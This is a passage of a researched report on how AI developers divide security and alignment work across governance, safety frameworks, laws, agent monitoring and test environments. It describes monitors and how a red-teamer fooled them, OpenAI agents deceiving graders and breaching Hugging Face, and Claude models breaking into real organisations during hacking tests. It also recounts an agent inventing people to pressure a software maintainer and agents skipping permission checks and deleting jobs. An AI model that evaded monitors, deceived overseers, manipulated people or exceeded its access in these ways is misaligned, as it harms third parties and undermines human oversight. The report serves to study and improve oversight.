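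The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees, separate from Anthropic's management, that chooses some of the company's directors. Since 29 April 2026 the scaling policy has required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. The Trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Those reports, like the one from February 2026, cover both security and alignment, so a trustee who reads one sees evidence on both.

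The Trust has a firmer written claim to both kinds of evidence than OpenAI's advisory group does, according to OpenAI's published descriptions. But the Trust depends on what Anthropic puts in the reports and briefings, and the log does not specify what the briefings must contain. An outside review partly makes up for this, because the reviewers can question the company's account and Anthropic cannot pick them alone. As the log describes them, the new powers let the Trust ask for information and check it, but not stop a training run or a release. The Trust has more influence indirectly, through the directors it chooses, but the board would be slow to act on a problem that develops over a weekend.

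Staff sometimes need a way around their managers as well. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the channels through which employees can report possible breaches of the scaling policy, and added a way to ask informally whether something counts as one. Its published policy on such reports also covers protection from retaliation. The issue also arises at other developers. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for a "breach of trust" after they had accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Anthropic's channel lets an alignment researcher who thinks the company is failing to protect a model as promised report it without first persuading the security team's managers. But the channel only covers breaches of the scaling policy, so concerns about conduct that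 breaks no written rule still have to go through the ordinary reporting lines.

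## What safety frameworks and laws ask of each team

Anthropic's reporting channel covers only breaches of its scaling policy, so an alignment researcher who wants to use it first needs to know what commitments the policy contains. Under most frontier safety frameworks, the developer names a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and strengthens its protections when a model has the capability or comes close. Someone has to carry out each protection, but the frameworks rarely specify which team.

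### From a capability finding to a protection

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Two of its four thresholds concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage, and one concerns AI that automates research.

The weapons thresholds require work from the security and safeguards teams but not from alignment researchers. The security team protects the weights. The safeguards team maintains the filters, vets users who get exemptions and pays outsiders to find ways around the filters.

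At the sabotage threshold, Anthropic promises only to publish regular risk reports describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk. In a separate column, it recommends a longer list of protections to the whole industry but does not guarantee that it will adopt them itself. Those protections would require both teams, with security staff dividing up the models' access and monitoring their use, and alignment researchers gathering evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

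The threshold for automated research involves the two teams most closely. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. Anthropic's plan then includes experimental security projects, central records of AI development, alignment assessments that use interpretability, and outside review of its risk reports. It recommends that the industry go further and reach roughly level 4 on RAND's security scale, with controls that even a chief executive could not bypass.

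In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to a securities filing of 10 November quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before the filing, Anthropic had concluded that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

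The November finding has a limited effect because most of the planned protections were already under way and Anthropic does not commit to level 4 security on its own. The plan includes outside review, but the policy's detailed rules require it only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and omits information important to judging the risk. The finding concerned future models, so it is unclear whether the next report will need a review unless the Trust asks for one.

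Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether protections are adequate. The policy gives the heads of security and alignment no vote, but it requires each risk report to cover security, safeguards and alignment, so specialists from all three have to contribute.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties security requirements more directly to test results. It tracks three categories of capability (biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement), and a "High" rating in any of them requires a set standard of security controls. For self-improvement at that level, security controls are the only protection it specifies. At "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate protections. The framework considers alignment evidence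 under a separate list of safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI can argue that the model cannot cause severe harm on its own, that it reliably follows human values and instructions, or that oversight and technical limits would contain it.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, ties its capability levels to RAND's security scale. It recommends about level 2 for models that could give dangerous help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate that research. It treats misalignment separately and proposes monitoring the model's reasoning as an early protection. For models with advanced research abilities, it calls for a written safety argument before large-scale internal deployment.

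| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly security | Protecting weights; experimental security projects | Security controls at "High" and above | Protection matched to RAND levels |
| Mainly alignment | Alignment assessments | Evidence that the model follows values and instructions | Research on misaligned reasoning |
| Both | Internal monitoring; risk reports | Oversight and limits on what a model can do | Safety arguments for large internal deployments |
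| Where the developer's own model appears as a threat | Sabotage threshold and risk reports | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Misalignment section |

Unlike the other two, Anthropic has no separate threshold for hacking ability. Becoming much better at breaking into computers therefore does not by itself trigger protections for a model, although Anthropic considers that ability when it assesses sabotage.

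### The excluded insider

All three developers consider that their own model might steal or sabotage, but they do so outside the part of their frameworks that sets the security standard. This leaves an odd gap at Anthropic, which amended a footnote in May 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its standard for protecting weights. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

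Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) defines a sophisticated insider as one who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An AI agent that helps run those systems fits this definition. If "insider" includes models, the weight-security standard excludes the agents best placed to take the weights. Anthropic expected that it would not give its model more access than a single human insider has unless it added safeguards. Still, the standard alone cannot show that the company is safe from its own models, so Anthropic argues in its risk reports that it is.

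### Anthropic's Risk Reports on its own models

The scaling policy requires a risk report every three to six months. The February report concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and described eight ways in which sabotage by a model could lead to catastrophe later. For each, Anthropic rated how much reassurance it drew from the model's apparent lack of inclination, which is alignment evidence, and from monitoring and related safeguards, which are closer to security. Six of the eight concern the use of models inside Anthropic:

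| What the model might do | Lack of inclination | Monitoring and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Do deliberately poor safety research | Strong | Weak |
| Tamper with a few important safety experiments | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupt the training data of later models | Strong | Moderate |
| Hide backdoors in code | Moderate | Moderate |
| Copy its weights out and run elsewhere | Moderate | Moderate |
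| Run an unmonitored copy inside the company | Moderate | Weak |

Monitoring was never rated "strong", so the case for safety depended heavily on the alignment team's tests. The case was weakest for the unmonitored copy, because neither kind of evidence was strong and Anthropic acknowledged that even one successful launch could have serious consequences.

Anthropic argued that the benefit of catching a model trying to steal its own weights arguably outweighed the damage if the model succeeded. That makes some sense for alignment research, where a clear case of misalignment would be valuable evidence. Security staff have less reason to accept it, since nobody can recall weights once they have been copied. Anthropic also warns in its report that criminals might steal the weights from wherever the model had put them, even if the model achieved nothing there.

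Anthropic judged the overall risk of catastrophe from its model's misaligned actions to be "very low but not negligible". It listed developments that would undermine this judgement. In one, models do nearly all the important work in a critical safety or security research function, and no human expert routinely reviews it in depth. In another, a new model is used in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it is doing.

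Anthropic's April update assessed alignment separately from monitoring and security. Its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February to July, combines them in one argument. The report first claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, then that the company's protections would probably limit the harm from less extreme kinds. The chapter on misalignment cites weight security, sandboxes and code review as supporting evidence. These security measures are a second line of defence, but Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company could prevent catastrophe if a model were pervasively misaligned and had hidden it.

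The August report raised the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that one other risk rose, the one involving known chemical and biological weapons, and that neither went above "low". Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the filters against bioweapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic had a written duty to maintain the filters, but this did not ensure that anyone checked whether they were on. It had not noticed the gap when it wrote the February report, and it later revised that report's verdict.

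In a review on the newsletter thezvi, also titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out other lapses in the report that bear on both teams, including unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that directly trained on misaligned behaviour. The first is a failure of access control and the second a failure of training, but anyone assessing the risk from a model needs to know about both.

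Outsiders have begun to check these reports, with varying access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Their organisation, METR, had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It published this second review five days before Anthropic's filing.

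### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The risk reports describe Anthropic's current protections, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for improving them in four areas: security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic defines security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models, and alignment as ensuring that the models do not cause harm autonomously, so a model's attempt to steal its own weights falls under both.

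Anthropic says that many of the goals require coordination "across reporting lines", and that publishing goals with dates acts as a "forcing function". This is the company's most direct public statement that its management structure alone does not produce the necessary cooperation. The only goal it labels cross-cutting is "eyes on everything", the plan for central records of AI development.

On 19 October 2026 Anthropic made its largest set of changes to the Roadmap since launching it in February. It reported that it had broadly achieved two experimental security projects, a prototype of an isolated network and a system for "inference verification". Inference verification checks that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. It is meant to detect an attacker who has altered a model after training, and it had already caught one harmless glitch. It could also help alignment researchers,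 because their tests are only informative if the model in use is the one they tested.

Anthropic also expanded its main security goal, a long list of improvements due by July 2027, to cover the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms. It removed a goal on testing safeguards, which it had met early, and added two policy goals. It retired its only alignment goal without setting a new one.

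Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the wording of the retired goal, which had a target date of 1 October. Anthropic had promised to maintain a public constitution describing how its Claude models should behave, check a sample of training data against it, test models for misalignment, and try its methods on deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic says it did most of this, but tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It stopped routinely using the new check on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

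The retired goal also let the Responsible Scaling Officer approve internal use of a new model before its alignment audit was complete, provided that Anthropic finished the audit and sought a second approval within a reasonable period. The scaling policy still requires Anthropic to describe such decisions in its next risk report, and to publish an analysis within 30 days of a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Neither requirement commits Anthropic to finishing the audit. Anthropic may well continue the practice, but staff who want to insist on it now have less published text to cite, at a time when the company expects its models to take over more research.

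Mowshowitz criticizes the Roadmap because its goals do not bind Anthropic. Anthropic itself calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and promises to grade its progress openly. It can change the goals at any time, although it says it will try not to weaken them merely because it has failed to meet them. It must disclose any missed goals in its next risk report.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite dropped this approach because of what Anthropic calls a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay development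 as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but this is unlikely to apply while rivals are close behind.

This is a serious argument against promising to pause alone, but a weaker one against binding goals that take few resources and depend on nobody else, such as finishing an alignment audit of every important internal model. The October changes also show that open grading can inform readers of a shortfall, in this case in some of the alignment testing, but the shortfall had no stated consequence.

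### Europe: the model as an insider threat

GovAI notes that California, New York and the European Union built rules on the companies' frameworks. Laws can also impose consequences for violations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

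The code's Safety and Security chapter addresses theft by the model itself more clearly than the companies' frameworks do. Signatories must specify which attackers their security should withstand, and must include insiders. The chapter's appendix on security extends insider threats to theft or sabotage "carried out by models". Its list of measures includes both background checks on staff and sandboxes that reduce the risk of a model copying itself out. The code treats a model copying out its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days of learning of it.

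The chapter requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, for managing them day to day, and for support, monitoring and independent assurance. It suggests who might hold these roles, such as a board committee or a chief risk officer. A company could comply with one manager in charge of both security and alignment, or with two managers who rarely meet, as long as somebody is responsible for each risk.

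The first test of these rules may concern containment. The Next Web (2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, reported that the European Commission was asking how the two companies contain and test their models after their agents reached outside systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the act would not apply to the testing stage, when the known escapes happened.

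### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover several matters that concern the two teams:

- how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties"
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight
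- which internal governance practices ensure that it carries all this out

Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The security team might have the record of the evasion, but judging whether the model was being deceptive is closer to alignment work. If the teams do not talk, the company could miss the deadline without either team knowing there was something to report.

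Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This gives some legal force to promises that were once voluntary, but it probably does not apply to the Roadmap's goals, because Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document and describes its scaling policy as voluntary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text largely follows California's law on what a framework must contain, including the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Security and alignment teams will therefore have much less time to compare evidence and agree on what happened than they have under California's usual deadline.

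Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. None of the three states requires a developer's security and alignment teams to share a manager, evidence or an incident procedure. An auditor could still expose a poor arrangement by comparing a company's written account of how it handles internal risks with what its staff do.

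## Who watches the AI agents working inside the company

An AI agent that works inside a developer's network leaves two records. Security staff keep an activity log for every account and machine, which lists logins, network connections, and changes to files and permissions. There is also a transcript, which contains the user's instructions, the agent's chain of thought and the commands it ran. Either record can trigger an alarm, but alarms from the log and alarms from the transcript usually go to different people.

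### Two records of one action

Suppose an agent searches for passwords, as Mythos Preview did, and uses one to enter another system. If the login is unusual for that account, detection software flags it and a security analyst decides whether to cut off access. Separately, another AI model reads the transcript and flags the passage about the password. An alignment researcher then tries to work out whether the agent was careless, cheating or pursuing some aim of its own.

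| | Security logs | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Logins, network traffic, changes to machines | Instructions, chain of thought, commands |
| What raises a flag | Rules and software that looks for unusual activity | Another AI model |
| Usual reader | Security staff on call | Alignment researchers |
| Usual response | Cut off access, isolate a machine | Find the cause, change the training |
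| Main blind spot | Misuse of permissions the agent really has | Activity that leaves no monitored transcript |

OpenAI's agents built their message board in May 2026 with credentials the company had given them. They did not need to exploit any software flaw, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, so a tool that looks for break-ins had little to find. Their chains of thought were more revealing, and when OpenAI later reviewed them, it found the models "highly explicit" about trying to deceive automated graders. OpenAI estimates that its current transcript monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate after studying the incident in detail, so the test favors the monitoring.

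Transcripts don't help against a thief who runs stolen weights elsewhere, or an employee who does damage without using AI. They are also weak evidence that research was done badly on purpose, because a bad experiment can look like an honest mistake. Anthropic excludes deliberately poor research from its claim that its monitors catch most kinds of misaligned behaviour by coding agents.

### From a flag to a decision

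Anthropic's April 2026 risk update describes how the company monitors its AI agents' transcripts, mainly "offline", meaning that a monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted. One monitor reads only what the agent wrote, including its chain of thought, and covers all such output from the most common agent software for most employees. A second monitor also reads the user's prompts. It covers a quarter of the exchanges in which a common coding agent takes an action, plus everything the first monitor flagged. Each monitor flags about 1% of ordinary traffic.

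Other software then discards about 95% of the second monitor's flags as likely false alarms and summarises the most worrying of the rest. Anthropic's AI control researchers, who study how to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, read about 50 sessions a week across both monitors. When they find something strange, they report it on the internal Slack, and staff discuss how much effort to spend on it.

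The monitors look for deception and sabotage, and for attempts to weaken Anthropic's security or make agents harder to observe, so some evidence that the security team needs reaches alignment researchers first. Mowshowitz would add a category for anything the monitor cannot explain, since odd behaviour often turns out to matter. That would probably catch more real problems, but it would also mean more reading.

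Anthropic tested the filter by inserting transcripts of five staged attacks into one day's traffic, and the filter forwarded four of them. It did worse with two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached a researcher through this route, probably because the filter prioritised behaviour that could lead to catastrophe. A security analyst might have ranked the deletions higher, because sabotage can also begin that way.

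The last step is the least formal. Staff might reverse the damage, patch a security hole, change the training or decide that the problem is too rare to pursue. The first two are mostly security work and the third is mostly alignment work, but in its account Anthropic does not name anyone responsible for choosing among these options. The company also acknowledged that it had not evaluated how well these investigations find or fix misalignment.

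### Three thousand false alarms for eight real cases

Large developers need filters because their agents produce a great many transcripts, very few of which contain serious misbehaviour. Suppose a company's agents produce 300 million transcripts a year, ten of those transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, and the monitor catches eight of the ten. The table shows what happens at three assumed false-alarm rates if researchers can read 50 flagged transcripts a week.

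| Assumed false-alarm rate | False flags per year | Flags read per real case | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 | about 37,500 | 115 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,000 | 376 | 60 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 | about 5 | under a week |

Even with one false alarm in 100,000, the researchers would fall further behind every year. Anthropic's first-stage rate of 1% isn't directly comparable, because it includes correct flags and because a monitor has many chances to raise a flag in a long transcript. But a 1% rate in this example would produce three million flags.

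A second filter can make the reading manageable. In the middle row, a filter that removed 99% of the false flags but also half of the real cases would leave researchers with 34 transcripts to read, four of them real cases. This trade-off is realistic. Mowshowitz notes that the filter in Anthropic's August report cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discarded most of the real cases in two of the company's tests.

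How much the loss matters depends on the cause. If one flaw in one model produced all eight cases, staff can discover it from four and then search the records for the others. If the cases have eight separate causes, four of those causes go unnoticed. Anthropic relies partly on misbehavior being repeated. It calculates that a model with many independent opportunities could not reliably misbehave exactly once. Even at the ideal rate for doing so, the model would misbehave either never or more than once about 63% of the time. Anthropic applies this argument only to damage it can undo, which is sensible. The argument provides little reassurance about the model weights, because the company could not undo even one successful theft.

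Security logs could help sort the flags. Suppose security tools flag one session in 1,000 for reasons unrelated to the transcript monitor's mistakes. Only about three of the monitor's 3,000 false flags would then appear on both lists. If the tools also flag half of the eight real cases, a researcher who checks the sessions on both lists first would find four real cases among about seven. Neither team could do this alone, since the security tools would raise 300,000 flags of their own.

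The gain would be smaller, because an approved hacking test can easily set off both alarms. Staff would still have to read flags that appear on only one list, or they would miss anything that shows up in only one record. The company would also need a way to match each transcript to the account and machine the agent used. This is simple to design in advance, but reconstructing the matches during an emergency is slow.

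Adding more human reviewers would not solve everything, because reviewers also make mistakes. When Anthropic checked its training tasks, it found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### Which agents the monitors cover

Anthropic monitored agents most heavily where its staff used them to write code. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the August report, the more thorough monitor covered only 0.2% of internal traffic outside coding in which a model used tools, and 0.02% of everything else. Training runs had separate monitors. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards, and it learned from the July incidents that this was not enough.

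By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and added a real-time monitor for evaluations. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar monitor for higher-risk training, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it. On the security side, the company expanded its monitoring of individual machines so that it can detect an unexpected process while it is still running.

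OpenAI had a comparable system for its own staff's coding agents. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reported in March 2026 that the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, triggered moderate alerts. That is roughly 46 a week, close to the number of sessions that Anthropic's researchers read. No real conversation triggered the highest level of alert. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, along with others they hadn't, but these results don't show how many cases both missed.

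The alerts went to OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team. So before July, OpenAI already had a way to bring both teams together over a suspicious transcript. But its chain-of-thought monitoring concentrated on internal coding, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test. For those agents, OpenAI relied much more on security tools and on staff who happened to notice something.

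OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every workload where a model has tools. It was still rolling this out when it published its technical report. Joint alerts are meant to reach security and research staff within 30 minutes. The security team is also getting consistent logs across research environments, more sensors on individual machines, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

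### METR's findings at four companies

METR examined monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings for the four companies together, without ranking them. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and a capable adversary could disable or fool them.

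METR still thought that monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models needed written reasoning to solve hard problems. METR based this view partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. Those statements don't cover accidental training on the chain of thought, which has happened at Anthropic.

The most direct test took place inside Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but could plan in private, whereas a model has to do most of its difficult planning in text that the company can read. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

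Anthropic's figures from the exercise fit this explanation. Its monitor caught 14 of 15 attacks devised by a model, but almost none of the attempts that used the researcher's best strategy. Anthropic has fixed some of the weaknesses and reported that none was as severe as those it already knew about. Mowshowitz points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because it means the company knew of worse ones.

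METR found that internal agents could plausibly begin small rogue operations, but that they could not hide a large operation from an active investigation or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. Both limits depend on a person having noticed something and acted. They also describe models from early 2026, and METR expected harder-to-stop operations to become substantially more plausible within months.

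### Checking which model is speaking

A company that monitors transcripts also assumes it knows which model produced them, and Anthropic's inference verification project is meant to confirm this. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then uses a random number to choose one. The general method is for someone with a trusted copy of the model, the same prompt and the same random numbers to repeat the calculation and compare the results. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the checker has to measure whether the differences are larger than rounding would explain. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on one such method, reports that the method needed only 300 tokens to recognise a model whose numbers had been compressed to save memory. It scored above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

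The same comparison can help detect stolen data hidden in ordinary-looking text, because hiding data forces some word choices that the model would not otherwise have made. If a model behaves strangely but its output passes the check, alignment researchers can look for the cause in its training or instructions instead of suspecting that someone swapped the weights. A misaligned model running exactly as its developer trained it would also pass, so the check cannot replace a monitor that reads what the model wrote.

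While building its prototype, Anthropic also began digitally signing all its internal token traffic. A signature lets the recipient confirm that nobody changed the text after the system signed it. The company dropped the project's earlier name, "provable inference", because it now considers several methods suitable for protecting the integrity of a model's output.

### Watching staff and agents together

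Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal calls for the company to have, by 1 January 2027, central records that would hold much of this evidence. The company wants to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious insiders, and also to check that nobody has manipulated a model's training and that its models follow their constitution. Security and alignment staff could then investigate from the same evidence. The published goal does not specify which team would receive which findings, or who would settle disagreements about them.

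Monitoring agents also raises a question about staff privacy, because transcripts record what employees write as well as what the agent does. Employees may ask an AI tool for help with a complaint about a manager, a medical problem or an idea they aren't ready to show a colleague. A login record reveals much less. Of Anthropic's two transcript monitors, the one that reads only the agent's output is less intrusive, though that output may repeat what the user wrote. The one that also reads prompts provides better evidence of whether a person told the agent to misbehave, which investigators need to avoid blaming the model for following an employee's instructions or blaming the employee for something the model did without being told to.

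Anthropic shares the full version of its Roadmap with all full-time employees, so they can learn more about its monitoring plans than outsiders can. The public version sets no limits on who may read staff prompts, how long the company keeps them, or managers' use of them in disciplinary cases, though internal policies may. Such limits matter most for an employee who uses an AI tool to draft a report of a safety violation, because a confidential reporting channel offers little protection if the managers named in the draft can read it in the monitoring records.

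One partial solution would be to remove users' names before alignment researchers read a transcript, since the researchers mainly need to know what the agent did and what it had been told. Security staff could restore a name when an investigation required it, with approval from a second person outside the employee's management. Getting approval would take time, so urgent cases would need an exception, and each use of it would be reviewed later. Removing names would also protect people imperfectly, because colleagues can often recognise someone from their project.

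Leaving some employees out of monitoring is a worse solution, because their agents go unmonitored too. The ai.rud.is post describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored offline. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found these agents only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

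## Who secures the environments where models are trained and tested

Anthropic did not watch models closely enough during tests, especially in environments that outside companies had built. During 2026, four Claude models reached the open internet in hacking exercises and broke into real organisations' systems, and nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time.

### Why these environments fall between the teams

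A test or training environment consists of the machines, tools and instructions a model works with, plus a way of scoring the result. Evaluators want to see the most a model can do, so they switch off safeguards. They have little choice when testing hacking skill, because the safeguards would interrupt the test. When Anthropic later ran the filters from its released models on the first three incidents it had found, the filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens. They were reacting to instructions that described a hacking exercise, so they would have stopped a properly sealed test just as quickly.

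Researchers also want working tools, which often need a network connection, but a security team would rather not have one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so they could download software and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker.

Security staff had reasons to worry more about other systems than about Anthropic's hacking tests. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data or sensitive internal systems, so an intruder would have found little worth stealing. The companies under attack were also supposed to be fictional. But the environment was a danger to everyone outside it because it contained an agent that was good at hacking and had been told to hack.

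Responsibility is even less clear when an outside supplier is involved. Anthropic blames the open internet connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, and either company could have checked the connection. According to Anthropic, the containment and monitoring it had been building for its internal agents did not cover evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

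### Four break-ins during one partner's tests

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It searched 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

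All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, which was false, and set no limits on where they could look. The models lacked the usual filters against misuse but had been through their normal safety training.

| Model | Complication besides the open connection | What the model did | How it ended |
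|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target by mistake, and the command for giving up did not work | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Copied user records and, in the worst run, deleted an account | The real company's system stopped responding |
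| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise referred to a real public software library | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application | It recognised a real company and stopped |

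Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so live monitoring would have had plenty of time to catch it. None of the models had to break out of a sandbox. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point and quotes an Irregular spokesperson saying the company's own investigation was continuing.

The incident with the early Opus 4.6 happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff noticed the gap while assembling records for METR. A search of the tests thought to have internet access will miss any that have it without anyone knowing.

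Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. METR (2026) also ran an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's experience is a reason to wait for the more detailed update METR has promised.

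### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

On 28 July, two days before Anthropic's disclosure, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test started reading the transcript within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* records that they ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day AISI withdrew all users' access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

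AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

In the worst case, the agent invented several people and used them to pressure a project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

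AISI's security and evaluation staff worked together quickly after the alarm, but the behaviour had begun earlier, on 25 July. The alarm came from general network monitoring because AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the test. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledged that it was too slow to revisit this judgement as models improved.

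The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's incidents are a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. One supplier built all four tests, so this is a reasonable explanation of how the models got online. It does not explain AISI's case, because the institute was using its own research environment and had deliberately opened the connection.

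### Testing Anthropic's diagnosis

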